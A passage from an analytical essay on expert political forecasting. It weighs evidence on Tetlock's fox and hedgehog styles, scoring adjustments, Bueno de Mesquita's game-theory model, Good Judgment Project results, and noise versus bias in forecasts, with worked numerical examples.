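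and a conditional forecast covers only the last term. An economist may have no idea whether Congress will pass a tariff and still know that the tariff would raise prices. The difficulty of scoring is a better reply, because it leaves Cochrane without a record to point to.

Hanson thinks the difficulty is mostly scale. In Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs*, he proposes collecting many conditional forecasts and scoring those whose conditions come true. If one condition in four came true, a study would need about 110,000 questions to get as many scored answers as Tetlock had. Hanson asks whether Cochrane would volunteer for such a study.

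Even that study would score only predictions of the outcome under a policy, while Cochrane cares about the policy's effect. Suppose an economist predicts growth of 2% with a stimulus and 1% without it. The stimulus passes, and growth is zero. Her forecast was wrong by two points, yet the stimulus may have added the one point she claimed, if the recession was deeper than anyone knew. Nobody can observe the same year without the stimulus. Economists can get closer to the effect by comparing places that adopted a policy with similar places that didn't. Such comparisons test the theory but don't rank forecasters.

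In the *Critical Review* symposium, Buturovic (2010) drew a harsher conclusion from Tetlock's results. *Putting Political Experts to the Test* argued that experts who fail to forecast something as simple as GDP growth deserve less trust when they make claims about the effects of policies. Cochrane would deny that growth is simple. He compares the average economist to a researcher who studies the physics of tornadoes and has no special knowledge of whether it will rain at the weekend.

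### Large surprises

Gardner and Tetlock suggest a defence they consider more plausible. When something very surprising happens, such as a collapse in growth or a sudden rise in international tension, some hedgehogs have usually predicted it. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, credits hedgehogs with foreseeing the civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the end of the internet bubble. Mainstream forecasts often miss such events. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) recalls that The Economist's forecast for 2011 contained no hint of the Arab uprisings that began to topple governments within weeks.

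These successes came with many false alarms. Tetlock's list includes predictions of a Dow Jones index of 36,000, a global depression and a nuclear attack by a developing country. Hedgehogs also hold extreme views in many different directions, so one of them will be right about almost any extreme event, with or without understanding it. We therefore can't establish skill from a list of successes without also counting the false alarms.

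But false alarms can be worth having. Suppose two forecasters each estimate the chance of a crisis next year in 100 countries, and crises then strike five of them. One forecaster, who knows the base rate and nothing else, says 5% for every country. The other, an alarmist, says 50% for 20 countries, which include four of the five crises, and 2% for the remaining 80. Their Brier scores are

Flat forecaster: (5 × 0.95² + 95 × 0.05²) / 100 = 0.048

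Alarmist: (20 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.98² + 79 × 0.02²) / 100 = 0.060

The flat forecaster has the better score. But suppose an aid agency can prepare a country for a crisis at a cost of 1 and fully avert a loss of 15. Preparing is worthwhile wherever the chance of a crisis exceeds 1 in 15, or about 6.7%. The agency would prepare in 20 countries if it trusted the alarmist and in none if it trusted the flat forecaster.

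| | Trusting the flat forecaster | Trusting the alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the forecasts | 0.048 | 0.060 |
| Cost of preparing | 0 | 20 |
| Crises in unprepared countries | 5 | 1 |
| Loss from those crises | 75 | 15 |
| Total cost | 75 | 35 |

The alarmist's forecasts lead to the better decision despite their worse score. He can separate dangerous countries from safe ones, which the flat forecaster can't do, but he exaggerates the danger. Of the countries he put at 50%, only 20% had a crisis. If he had said 20% for them and 1.25% for the rest, the agency would have prepared in the same places, and his Brier score would have been 0.042, better than the flat forecaster's. His exaggeration worsened his score but did the agency no harm.

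The result depends on the size of the loss. The alarmist is the better guide if the loss is between 5 and 50 times the cost of preparing. With a loss of 3, trusting him would cost 23 and trusting the flat forecaster 15. The result also depends on where he raises the alarm. If he picked his twenty countries at random, they would contain one crisis on average, and preparing in them would bring the total cost to 80, which is worse than doing nothing. He needs to catch at least two of the five crises to improve on doing nothing.

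Foxes beat Tetlock's hedgehogs on discrimination as well as calibration, so on average the hedgehogs were not like the alarmist. They could still be good at predicting rare, large events, since an average over thousands of ordinary questions could hide that skill. Gardner and Tetlock say that whether the hits justify the false alarms is a value judgment. How much a missed crisis matters is a value judgment, but the number of false alarms per hit can be counted, and they don't give that count in their reply.

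### Adjusting the scores

Tetlock also tested whether a fairer scoring system would rescue hedgehogs. An adjustment had to make up the gap of 0.04 on his composite measure to bring them level with foxes. LeCompte and Collins describe the results of Tetlock's attempts:

| Objection | Adjustment | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Some questions were harder than others | Allow for difficulty | Both groups gained, so hedgehogs did not catch up |
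| Bold forecasts that come true deserve more | Extra credit for correct answers of 0% or 100% | No reasonable credit made up for the bold misses |
| It was the right mistake to make | Penalize the preferred error less | The gap stayed open |
| It nearly happened | Partial credit for near misses | Narrowed the gap, but only implausibly large credit closed it |
| The forecast did not really fail | Allow for disputed outcomes | No help, since both groups disputed outcomes about equally often |
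| Extreme optimists and pessimists drag the average down | Correct for their overestimates of change | The gap stayed open |

Question difficulty matters because some variables hardly ever change. An expert on a stable democracy can score well by predicting more of the same, while an expert on a country in turmoil cannot. If hedgehogs had answered harder questions than foxes, their scores would have improved more than foxes' scores once Tetlock adjusted for difficulty.

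Partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs the most because they had more misses, but a hypothetical case shows why they need so much of it to catch up. An expert gives a coup a 90% chance of success, a rival gives it 10%, and the coup fails, so their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.01. If the judges agree that the coup came close and count the outcome as 0.4 instead of 0, the expert's score improves to 0.25 and the rival's worsens to 0.09, so the expert still loses. To draw level, she would need the judges to count the failed coup as half a success.

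The crisis example is an extreme version of the adjustment for the right mistake, because it counts a missed crisis as 15 times worse than an unnecessary preparation. Such weights can reverse a ranking, but the ones Tetlock tried did not. His hedgehogs evidently caught too few of the events that mattered, or raised too many false alarms to catch them. A hedgehog could still object to which weights Tetlock considered reasonable, because forecasting data can't settle how heavily to count a missed war.

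Hedgehogs had other complaints that no change to the scores could address. Some said the questions covered too short a period, because single events are hard to predict but the long-term trend is clear. Tetlock replied that their theories predicted different trends, so only a few of them could be right. This is a good argument against hedgehogs as a group, but not against an individual hedgehog whose theory happens to be true. Others said they had never aimed for accuracy, because they spoke to influence events or to please reporters who wanted a sound bite. LeCompte reports that this motive was unrelated to either forecasting style or accuracy.

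One of Tetlock's results favours hedgehogs, but only in groups. Collins notes that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs' extreme errors went in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. A reader who can consult many hedgehogs with different views therefore loses little accuracy compared with one who consults many foxes. According to Tetlock's 2007 talk, the smartest foxes do something similar themselves, borrowing fragments of ideas from the whole range of hedgehogs. They can only borrow ideas that someone has already developed, and individual accuracy scores don't measure that contribution.

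### Questions with easy answers

Caplan objects that Tetlock's questions were too hard to show what experts know. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, published on Bet On It, he points out that Tetlock deliberately left out what he called "dumb questions", and argues that experts would have done very well on those.

Including easy questions could raise an expert's average lead over a chimp even if she knew no more than before. A chimp gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third, so its squared error on the outcome that occurs is 0.44. On a hard question, an expert might give that outcome 40%, for an error of 0.36 and a lead of 0.08. On an easy question, she would give it 99%, for an error close to zero and a lead of 0.44. If half the questions were easy instead of none, her average lead would rise from 0.08 to 0.26.

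The argument appeals especially to hedgehogs, because a theory's most reliable predictions soon become too obvious for anyone to ask about. An economist might predict that a government that pays all its bills by printing money will cause rapid inflation, or that a rent ceiling far below the market rent will cause a shortage of flats. Tetlock had little reason to include such questions, so his experts got no credit for knowing the answers.

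Writing on Econlib (2005) soon after Tetlock's book came out, Caplan was mainly concerned with the reputation of experts in general. He feared that demagogues would use the book to dismiss expertise, and pointed out that the only laymen in the study, Berkeley undergraduates, did far worse than both the experts and the chimp. He thought the book's real lesson was that experts could raise their credibility if they stopped overreaching. This is close to the view of Tetlock, who found overreaching especially in hedgehogs.

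Adding easy questions would not close the gap between hedgehogs and foxes either. Both groups know, for example, that printing money causes inflation. If half the questions were so easy that everyone got them right, the average gap would shrink by half, but foxes would still be ahead. Hedgehogs would gain only from questions that they can use their theory to answer confidently and correctly, and that other informed people get wrong. Friedman's 1968 argument addressed a hard question of this kind.

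Collins's second reply applies to experts of every style. He says the fair comparison is with a simple rule that extends recent trends, not with a chimp. Overcoming Bias gives the scores of two such rules, which start from each country's recent record. The cautious version scored 0.035 and the aggressive one 0.025, against 0.015 for foxes. Statistical models that predict a variable from its own past and the past of related variables scored 0.07 and explained 47% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best foxes. The rules and models faced the same questions as the experts, so the difficulty of the questions can't explain why the experts did worse. Trend rules would also get many easy questions right, because the obvious answer is usually that things will go on as they are.

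### A theory supplied with facts by specialists

Bueno de Mesquita (2010) rejects the choice between the two styles. In *Judging Judgment*, his contribution to the symposium, he argues that specialists on a country know many facts but have no reliable method for turning them into predictions. He would get the facts from these specialists and make the predictions with game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the result depends on what others choose. Gardner and Tetlock describe this as combining the foxes' local knowledge with the hedgehogs' deductive reasoning.

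For a given dispute, specialists list the people or groups with a stake in it. They estimate each one's preferred outcome on a numerical scale, its influence, and its salience, meaning how much it cares about the issue. The model then simulates rounds of bargaining and predicts where the players will end up. A newer version adds flexibility, a player's willingness to compromise instead of holding out and losing.

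A simple benchmark uses the same estimates without any bargaining. It is the average of the players' preferred outcomes, weighted by influence times salience. Take a dispute over how far to open a market, from 0 (closed) to 100 (fully open):

| Player | Preferred outcome | Influence | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 20 | 60 | 50 | 3,000 |
| Exporters | 80 | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |
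| Unions | 10 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |

The weighted average is (20 × 3,000 + 80 × 3,000 + 10 × 2,000) / 8,000, or 40. The exporters have half the ministry's influence but carry the same weight because they care twice as much. If the game theory improves the forecast, simulated bargaining should come closer than 40 to the real outcome.

Bueno de Mesquita's best-known claim is that his model had a 90% success rate, a figure from an evaluation at the CIA by the former analyst Stanley Feder. The questions included who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would fail. By Bueno de Mesquita's own account, however, the specialists who supplied the data also got the direction right 90% of the time. The model's advantage was precision. It was exactly right in about 60% of cases, twice the specialists' rate. Feder found that when the two disagreed, the model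 was right.

In 2009, Tetlock called this record impressive but doubted what it showed. A meteorologist can be right 90% of the time by predicting no rain in Phoenix, and anyone can predict every war by always predicting war. Bueno de Mesquita answered with two sets of tests. In one, he gave the model 1980 data on about 100 countries, had it predict how democratic each would be in every year up to 2008, and compared its predictions with the assumption that nothing would change. In the other, he compared the model's predictions of European Union decisions with the weighted average. The errors below are averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

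| Test | Model's error | Benchmark's error |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 (no change) |
| Democracy, 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 (no change) |
| Democracy, 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 (no change) |
| 9 EU issues with full data | 8.9 | 11.8 (weighted average) |
| 37 EU issues without an earlier policy to fall back on | 16.9 | 19.4 (weighted average) |
| All 162 EU issues | 22.8 | 22.5 (weighted average) |

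The results on democracy suggest that a theory may predict well over decades even if it does worse than "no change" in the first ten years. But Bueno de Mesquita designed this version of the model long after 1980, and although he gave it no later data, he already knew how the Cold War had ended. The end of the Cold War also changed many countries at once, so the test contains far fewer than 100 independent cases. He reports only 8 errors in 98 predictions of whether a country's regime would change at all, whereas predicting change for every country would have produced 26. This is good evidence against the charge of false alarms, though each predicted change had 28 years to happen.

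On the European decisions, the model's advantage disappears when all 162 issues are included. Bueno de Mesquita favoured the smaller sets because he designed the model for competitive bargaining, and on the other 125 issues members could fall back on an existing policy. He also lacked estimates of flexibility for most issues, so he had to give every player the same middling value. When he did this on the nine issues with full data, the model's error rose from 8.9 to 21.9, which is almost twice the weighted average's error. Much of the model's success on those nine therefore came from the specialists' estimates of who would compromise, which are hard to separate from political judgment.

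None of these tests compares the model with the plain average of the same specialists' own forecasts, the benchmark that Gardner and Tetlock asked for in 2011. Bueno de Mesquita's tests do include a weighted average, but it combines the positions of the players in a dispute, not the specialists' predictions. An average of forecasts often beats 80% or more of the forecasters who contributed to it, so a model that outperforms 80% of its specialists may do no better than their average. Gardner and Tetlock also asked for a neutral referee, public data, scoring rules fixed in advance, and the strongest available competitors.

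Hanson similarly wanted an open competition, scored on accuracy, in which a wide range of foxes could try to match Cochrane and Bueno de Mesquita, whom he considered typical hedgehogs. Bueno de Mesquita protested in Cato Unbound's *The Tests Are Underway* that he had published forecasts in journals for decades before the outcomes were known, and had made his software free for academic use. In 2003 he had entered a contest run by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US defence department, which applied about six quantitative methods to the same questions about al-Qaeda's tactics and targets over two years. By his account, his method won and was also the cheapest.

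Hanson praised him for this in Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* but did not accept it as a fair test. The rivals in the 2003 contest were probably all hedgehog methods too. Journal forecasts would count only if foxes had known the topics and dates early enough to publish their own on the same questions. Bueno de Mesquita had by then given Tetlock dozens of his students' forecasts, hoping Tetlock could compare them with others in IARPA's upcoming tournament. A win there would have been evidence for the method, whatever its users scored on Tetlock's questionnaire, since a fox can run a game-theory model as easily as a hedgehog can.

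## The case that style matters little

If foxes and hedgehogs can use the same methods, accuracy may depend mostly on method, ability and effort, and little on a person's general style of thinking. Someone who takes this view can accept Tetlock's 2005 result and still argue that the foxes' advantage was small compared with other influences, or specific to the experts he recruited. Much of the evidence comes from tournaments that Tetlock helped to run.

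### A retest with 743 volunteers

Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams that competed in IARPA's forecasting tournament. Before forecasting, its volunteers took about two hours of psychological and political tests, one of which placed them on a scale from hedgehog to fox. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues reported on the 743 people who took part in both of the first two years and made at least 30 predictions.

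These people were volunteers, not professional pundits. The project recruited them through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a bachelor's degree. Their average age was 36, and 83% were men. IARPA chose the 199 questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by 1 April 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt. Volunteers chose which questions to answer, averaging 121 each, and could revise a forecast until the question closed. Because some people picked easier questions than others, Mellers and colleagues compared each score with the scores of everyone else who answered the same question.

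Some volunteers were consistently better forecasters than others. After the first 25 questions had closed, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters so far, who had answered only about 15 questions each. The two groups' scores stayed more than half a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) apart for the rest of the two years. A personality test that captured the source of this difference in skill should therefore have predicted the volunteers' scores.

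The table shows how strongly each measure predicted accuracy. A positive correlation means that people who scored higher on the measure tended to forecast better. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in accuracy that the measure accounts for.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of updating | 0.49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
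| Time spent before forecasting | 0.30 | 9% |
| Intelligence | 0.22 | 5% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 5% |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | 3% |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 1% |
| Fox style | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| Low need for closure | 0.03 | 0.1% |

Actively open-minded thinking is the tendency to look for evidence against one's own view and to revise that view. All three measures of thinking style are at the bottom of the table. For the 2005 study, Atanasov and Himmelstein give the correlation between fox style and calibration as 0.30 in their text and 0.35 in their table. At 0.35, style accounted for 12% of the variation among Tetlock's experts, compared with less than 1% among the volunteers.

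The project assigned people to teams and training at random, so those two correlations reflect the effects of teamwork and training. The others could have many causes. If half the volunteers worked in teams, a correlation of 0.30 means team members scored about 0.6 standard deviations better than people who worked alone. A volunteer one standard deviation closer to the fox end scored 0.09 standard deviations better. An organiser would need forecasters about seven standard deviations foxier, who don't exist, to gain as much as by putting people into teams.

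The project chose its "superforecasters" by their scores alone, placing the top 2% in elite teams. David Epstein's book *Range* (2019) described this as finding the "foxiest forecasters". Atanasov and Himmelstein point out that the project did not use the fox scale to select superforecasters or to weight anyone's forecasts. Epstein told them he planned to correct the sentence.

### Reading the correlation

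Mellers and colleagues write that, of the three measures of thinking style, only actively open-minded thinking was significantly related to accuracy. Their own numbers don't support so sharp a distinction. The usual test divides a correlation by its margin of chance error:

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

The fox correlation (r = 0.09, n = 743) has a t of about 2.5. That is above the 1.96 needed to pass the conventional 5% test, and a t that large would occur by chance in a little more than one in a hundred studies. The reported t for open-minded thinking is 2.51, so both results pass or fail the same conventional thresholds. The fox correlation is probably real, but the data fit any true value from about 0.02 to 0.16, and even the top of that range is less than half the 2005 figure.

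There is also some doubt about which questions the volunteers answered. Mellers and colleagues describe a single question that summarized Berlin's essay and asked people to rate themselves from 1 (very fox-like) to 5 (very hedgehog-like). Yet the scores in their results table run from 1.9 to 6, which is impossible on a five-point question. The Good Judgment Project's *Survey Results*, a feedback page for volunteers, describes a scale from 1 (fox) to 7 (hedgehog) made up of several statements, including one about often stepping outside one's preferred framework and one about finding that sound principles make surprising events predictable. The page gives a mean of 3.81 and a standard deviation of 0.52, close to the 3.82 and 0.54 in the published table. The 0.09 therefore very probably comes from this longer scale. If so, Mellers and colleagues misread the average when they called their volunteers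 slightly hedgehog-like, because 3.82 is on the fox side of the seven-point scale's midpoint of 4.

Atanasov and Himmelstein later tested a ten-statement version on project data from four seasons. Among the 311 people who had worked alone and had fox scores, the correlation was 0.08 and not significant, which they describe as a replication of the earlier null result. But 0.08 is almost the same as the earlier 0.09. It fell short of significance because the sample was less than half as large, and it is compatible with true values from about −0.03 to 0.19. The data also come from the same project and overlap with the earlier seasons, so the two results are better treated as one estimate of just under 0.1 than as two failures to find an effect.

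Open-minded thinking has not predicted accuracy much better. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in IARPA's next tournament, its correlation with accuracy was 0.15 in the first season, when the forecasters were volunteers, and zero in the second, when they were paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

### Why the effect shrank

Part of the drop from 0.35 to 0.09 may come from a change in how accuracy was measured. The 2005 figure is a correlation with calibration, while the later one is a correlation with the whole Brier score, which also depends on discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Among the project's forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that total accuracy had a correlation of 0.51 with calibration and 0.71 with discrimination. Most of these forecasters were fairly well calibrated, and the best stood out for their discrimination. If fox style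 improved only calibration, a correlation of 0.35 with calibration would become 0.35 × 0.51, or 0.18, with the total score. This calculation somewhat overstates the loss, because Tetlock's foxes were also better at discrimination.

The scale was also unreliable. Cronbach's alpha, which is usually between 0 and 1, measures how consistently people answer the statements on a scale. For the ten fox statements it was 0.31. That implies an average correlation of only about 0.04 between any two statements, so someone's answer to one is almost no help in predicting their answer to another. Reliability this low makes the scale's correlation with anything else look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability, which raises 0.09 to 0.16. For open-minded thinking, with an alpha of 0.65, the corrected correlation is 0.12.

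Together these two problems could account for nearly the whole drop. Multiplying 0.18 by the square root of 0.31 gives 0.10, almost exactly the figure Mellers and colleagues found. On this reading, fox style mattered as much as before, but the later studies measured it badly. The calculation favors this explanation because it treats Tetlock's original questionnaire as perfectly reliable.

The result for need for closure makes this reading harder to accept. More than half the points on the 2005 questionnaire came from statements much like those in a test of need for closure, and the project gave its volunteers such a test. Its alpha was 0.55, well above the fox scale's, but its correlation with accuracy was only 0.03, or at most 0.04 after correcting for reliability. Bad wording in the newer fox statements can't explain this weak correlation. Differences between the two groups of people, or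 between their tasks, are a better explanation.

Tetlock's experts were professionals, and many had a theory to defend, whereas the volunteers had no professional reputation at stake. The volunteers also answered questions on dozens of countries, so few of them were specialists forecasting in their own field, where Tetlock's hedgehogs had done worst. A stronger retest would use professionals who follow a school of thought. *Tetlock CV 2024* lists a 2025 article in *Critical Review* on the forecasting accuracy of geopolitical schools of thought, but that subject is closer to whether the theories are true than to the style of the people who hold them.

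Few of the volunteers can have been extreme hedgehogs. Their scores had a mean of 3.82 and a standard deviation of 0.54 on the seven-point scale, so about 95% of them would score between 2.7 and 4.9. A narrow range of scores weakens any correlation, just as height would hardly predict success among basketball players who were all two metres tall. If a sample of pundits had twice the spread, the same underlying relationship would produce a correlation of about 0.18. But the spread may look narrow because the scale is unreliable. When a person's ten answers are only weakly related, high and low answers cancel out, and almost everyone's average ends up near the middle. The corrections for range and reliability therefore overlap, and applying both in full would partly double-count the same problem.

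IARPA's questions left less room for grand theories. They stayed open for 109 days on average, against one to five years for most of the forecasts Tetlock had scored in 2005. Over three months, a theory about the decline of authoritarian states adds little to what a news reader already knows. AI Impacts adds that IARPA chose questions for which reasonable probabilities fell between 10% and 90%. This removed many of the cases where a hedgehog might make a very confident forecast and be either right or badly wrong.

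The project also gave volunteers constant feedback, recalculating their Brier scores whenever a question closed and publishing a leaderboard. Some volunteers were also trained to look at similar past cases, average several estimates and beware of wishful thinking, which amounts to teaching them to work like foxes. A hedgehog who sees his score get worse every few weeks has a reason to stop saying 95%, even if he dislikes ambiguity. Mellers and colleagues found that practice made another trait, abstract reasoning, less important. The correlation between accuracy and scores on a test of abstract reasoning was 0.22 on the first 50 questions and 0.10 on the last 50. They did not publish the same comparison for fox style, but feedback could well have reduced its importance too.

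Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that people had learned which answers made them look good. By 2011 Tetlock's result was well known, and a volunteer for his project might have wanted to score as a fox. If volunteers had answered that way, the average should have been far towards the fox end, but it was close to the middle. The same people gave themselves 5.9 out of 7 for open-minded thinking, so any self-flattery was more likely there.

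### Style in what people write

Self-description may be a poor way to find out how someone forecasts. In Tetlock's original study, foxes revised their beliefs much more than hedgehogs after a failed forecast. Yet among the volunteers, people who called themselves foxes changed their forecasts about as often as people who called themselves hedgehogs (the correlation between fox scores and frequency of updating was only 0.02).

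Frequency of updating was the best predictor of accuracy in the study, but it doesn't identify people with better initial judgment. When Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, updating frequency no longer predicted accuracy. Updating improves scores partly because a forecast made a week before the deadline is easier than one made three months before. Atanasov and Himmelstein found a lower correlation between updating frequency and accuracy, 0.32, in a different selection of the project's forecasters. They also found that people who changed their probabilities in small steps were more accurate than people who made large changes. They advise anyone looking for open-minded forecasters to pay more attention to how often people update and less to questionnaires.

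Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, looked for style in people's written reasons for their forecasts. They illustrate the method with a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between June and September. One forecaster wrote about Kim Jong Un's mind and his need for attention. Another noted that the last known launch of that kind had been in 2017. The second forecaster took the outside view, starting from how similar cases turned out instead of from the details of the current one.

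The researchers used only each person's first explanation on a question, so that later revisions would not affect the result, and included only people who had explained at least ten forecasts. Software rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which Tetlock's coders had judged by hand in the experts' short essays. It also distinguished two kinds of complexity. Dialectical complexity involves conflicts between points of view, the "however" pattern that Tetlock associated with foxes. Elaborative complexity involves multiple reasons for one side, the "moreover" pattern he associated with hedgehogs. To detect the outside view, the researchers trained a program on 100 pairs of explanations, in which one of each pair mentioned similar cases and the other didn't. The program learned to look for words such as "average", "past" and "year".

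Atanasov and Himmelstein list the resulting correlations with accuracy, which come from two studies:

| Feature of the written reasons | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of similar past cases | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Integrative complexity | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Elaborative complexity | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Number of words | 0.12 | 0.22 |

These correlations are two or three times the one for the fox questionnaire. In 2005, the written measures and the questionnaire did about equally well. Atanasov and Himmelstein give a correlation of about 0.37 between balanced explanations and lower overconfidence, and 0.31 between integrative complexity and calibration, close to the questionnaire's 0.35. By the later period, the written measures had lost some of their predictive power and the questionnaire had lost most of its power. This is a serious objection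 to concluding from the questionnaires that style doesn't matter.

In the written evidence, however, some of what looks like a fox's balance could be effort, which hedgehogs can also make. Karvetski and colleagues expected dialectical complexity to predict accuracy and elaborative complexity not to, because piling up reasons on one side tends to make people overconfident. In both studies elaborative complexity predicted accuracy too, though less well. So did the number of words. People who write more have more room for both kinds of reasoning, and they may also be working harder.

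The best predictor in the second study, mentioning similar past cases, is a method more than a style. A convinced Marxist or libertarian can look up how often North Korea has launched missiles. Karvetski and colleagues also found that training and teamwork made people more accurate and made their explanations more like those of superforecasters. If a short course can change how people explain their forecasts, the written measures partly reflect learned skills, which an organiser can improve without asking anyone to change their outlook.

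### Forecasts from a formula

Statistical models have no thinking style, yet in Tetlock's 2005 study they explained more than twice as much of the variation in outcomes as the best foxes did. On his composite measure, the average fox beat the average hedgehog by 0.04, and the models beat the average fox by 0.055. Even the cautious rule that extended recent trends beat the foxes by 0.02, half the gap between the two styles.

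The models were of a kind that economists call autoregressive distributed lag models. "Autoregressive" means that the model predicts a variable from its own past values. "Distributed lag" means that it also uses past values of other variables, whose influence it spreads over several periods. A simple version for a country's economic growth might be

growth next year = 1.2 + 0.4 × growth this year + 0.1 × growth last year − 0.2 × rise in interest rates this year − 0.1 × rise in interest rates last year

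The analyst chooses which variables to include, and a computer finds the numbers that would have best fitted the country's past record. The numbers here are invented. Suppose growth was 4% in both years, and interest rates rose by two points last year and one point this year. The forecast is 1.2 + 1.6 + 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 2.8%. It is lower than this year's growth because high growth in the past was usually followed by growth closer to normal.

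Tetlock's questions asked for probabilities, so the forecast needs a margin of error. If the model's past errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a forecast of 2.8% becomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Growth below 1.75% | 24% |
| Growth from 1.75% to 3.25% | 38% |
| Growth above 3.25% | 38% |

An expert impressed by two years of 4% growth might have given the highest range a 70% or 80% probability. The model spreads its probabilities more widely because its calculation includes its past errors.

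Such a model partly resembles each style but lacks the essential feature of either. It applies one formula to every year, as a hedgehog applies one theory, but the formula doesn't rest on any idea of why growth slows after a boom. It combines several pieces of evidence, as a fox does, but has no step for comparing arguments or judging whether this year is different. It just gives past values the weights that worked before, which is enough to avoid overestimating change and overstating confidence, two mistakes common among Tetlock's experts.

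The models have limits. They need a long numerical record, and no such record could settle whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria on 31 January 2012, which was one of the tournament's questions. They also depend on past relationships continuing, which is why economists who relied on statistics from the 1960s were misled about inflation and unemployment. And someone has to pick the variables and decide whether to trust the result. A hedgehog might leave out a variable that is unimportant in his theory, or overrule the model when he disagrees with its forecast. The models' success shows that both foxes and hedgehogs would often do better to rely on a formula where one exists. But many political questions have no such formula, and the difference between foxes and hedgehogs can still matter for those.

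### Random error

One advantage of a formula over a human forecaster is that it always gives the same answer for the same numbers. A person may say 60% on Monday and 75% on Friday without having learned anything relevant. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model to estimate how much this kind of inconsistency hurts accuracy, and how much of the Good Judgment Project's success came from reducing it.

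They explain its three components with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The chance is 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss can do better, by saying 0% after tails and 50% after heads. That is information. If she also believes, wrongly, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 60% after heads, and her forecasts are too high on average. That is bias. Another forecaster hears the result of an unrelated toss and takes it for the first one. He also says 0% or 50%, and his average is the correct 25%, but the changes in his forecast have nothing to do with the outcome. That is noise. Their Brier scores can be worked out from the possible results:

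| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Has no information | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Knows the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Knows the first toss, thinks the coin favours heads | 0% or 60% | 0.130 |
| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

In this example the bias barely reduces accuracy, while the noise makes the forecaster worse than someone who knows nothing. Other numbers would give a different balance, so we need to compare the three among real forecasters.

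For real events, the model treats all the evidence that bears on an outcome as adding up to a single number, Z*. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression of this number, Z₀, from whatever evidence she has noticed. The three components are

Bias = average of Z₀ − average of Z*

Information = covariance of Z₀ and Z*

Noise = variance of Z₀ − covariance of Z₀ and Z*

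Variance measures how much the impressions vary, and covariance measures how much they vary together with the truth. Noise is the remaining variation. Nobody can observe Z* or Z₀, but Satopää and colleagues could use many people's forecasts on many events to estimate all three components for a whole group and compare that group with another.

Reduced noise was the main reason that trained forecasters did better than untrained ones, teams did better than people who worked alone, and superforecasters did better than everyone else. This was true even of training, which the project had designed to correct biases. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, a related paper by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, found that averaging many people's forecasts also works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex methods reduce bias and extract more information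 as well.

If random error is the largest removable problem, a steady hedgehog could forecast better than an erratic fox. Foxes may even be more prone to random error in one respect. Attention to irrelevant evidence counts as noise in the model, and someone who considers many partial explanations has more chances to be swayed by an irrelevant one. Something like this happened in Tetlock's scenario exercise, where foxes gave too much weight to stories that hedgehogs dismissed.

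But the model's noise can include individual forecasters' consistent biases as well as their inconsistency. In its basic form, the model gives each group a single figure for bias, which shows only whether the group's probabilities are too high or too low overall. Suppose a group contains one hedgehog who always expects governments to fall and another who always expects them to survive. Both are consistent and badly biased, but their errors cancel, so the group's bias figure is close to zero and their disagreement counts as noise. Tetlock's hedgehogs differed in this way, which is why the average of their forecasts was so much better than most of the individual forecasts. Some of the noise that training and teamwork removed could therefore have been the one-sidedness that Tetlock blamed for the hedgehogs' failures.

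## When many weak cues beat one deep model

If training and teamwork improved forecasts mainly by reducing random error, the foxes' lead in Tetlock's study may come more from averaging out errors than from character. A fox combines many weak cues, pieces of evidence that each shift a forecast only a little, and their errors partly cancel. A hedgehog is more likely to rely on one deep model, meaning a single causal theory or close analogy, so nothing offsets the model's errors. A hedgehog who averaged ten good cues would get the same benefit as a fox. The benefit would be very small for either of them if all ten cues came from the same newspaper, because the cues would probably share many errors.

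### How much averaging helps

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate a government's share of the vote. She has N cues, such as a poll, the state of the economy and the last election result. Each gives an estimate that is typically wrong by s percentage points, where s is the standard deviation of the error and s² is its variance. None of the estimates is too high or too low on average. The errors of any two cues have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

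The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair. There are N variances of s² each and N(N − 1) ordered pairs with a covariance of rs² each, so

Variance of the sum = Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²

The average is the sum divided by N, and dividing by N divides the variance by N²:

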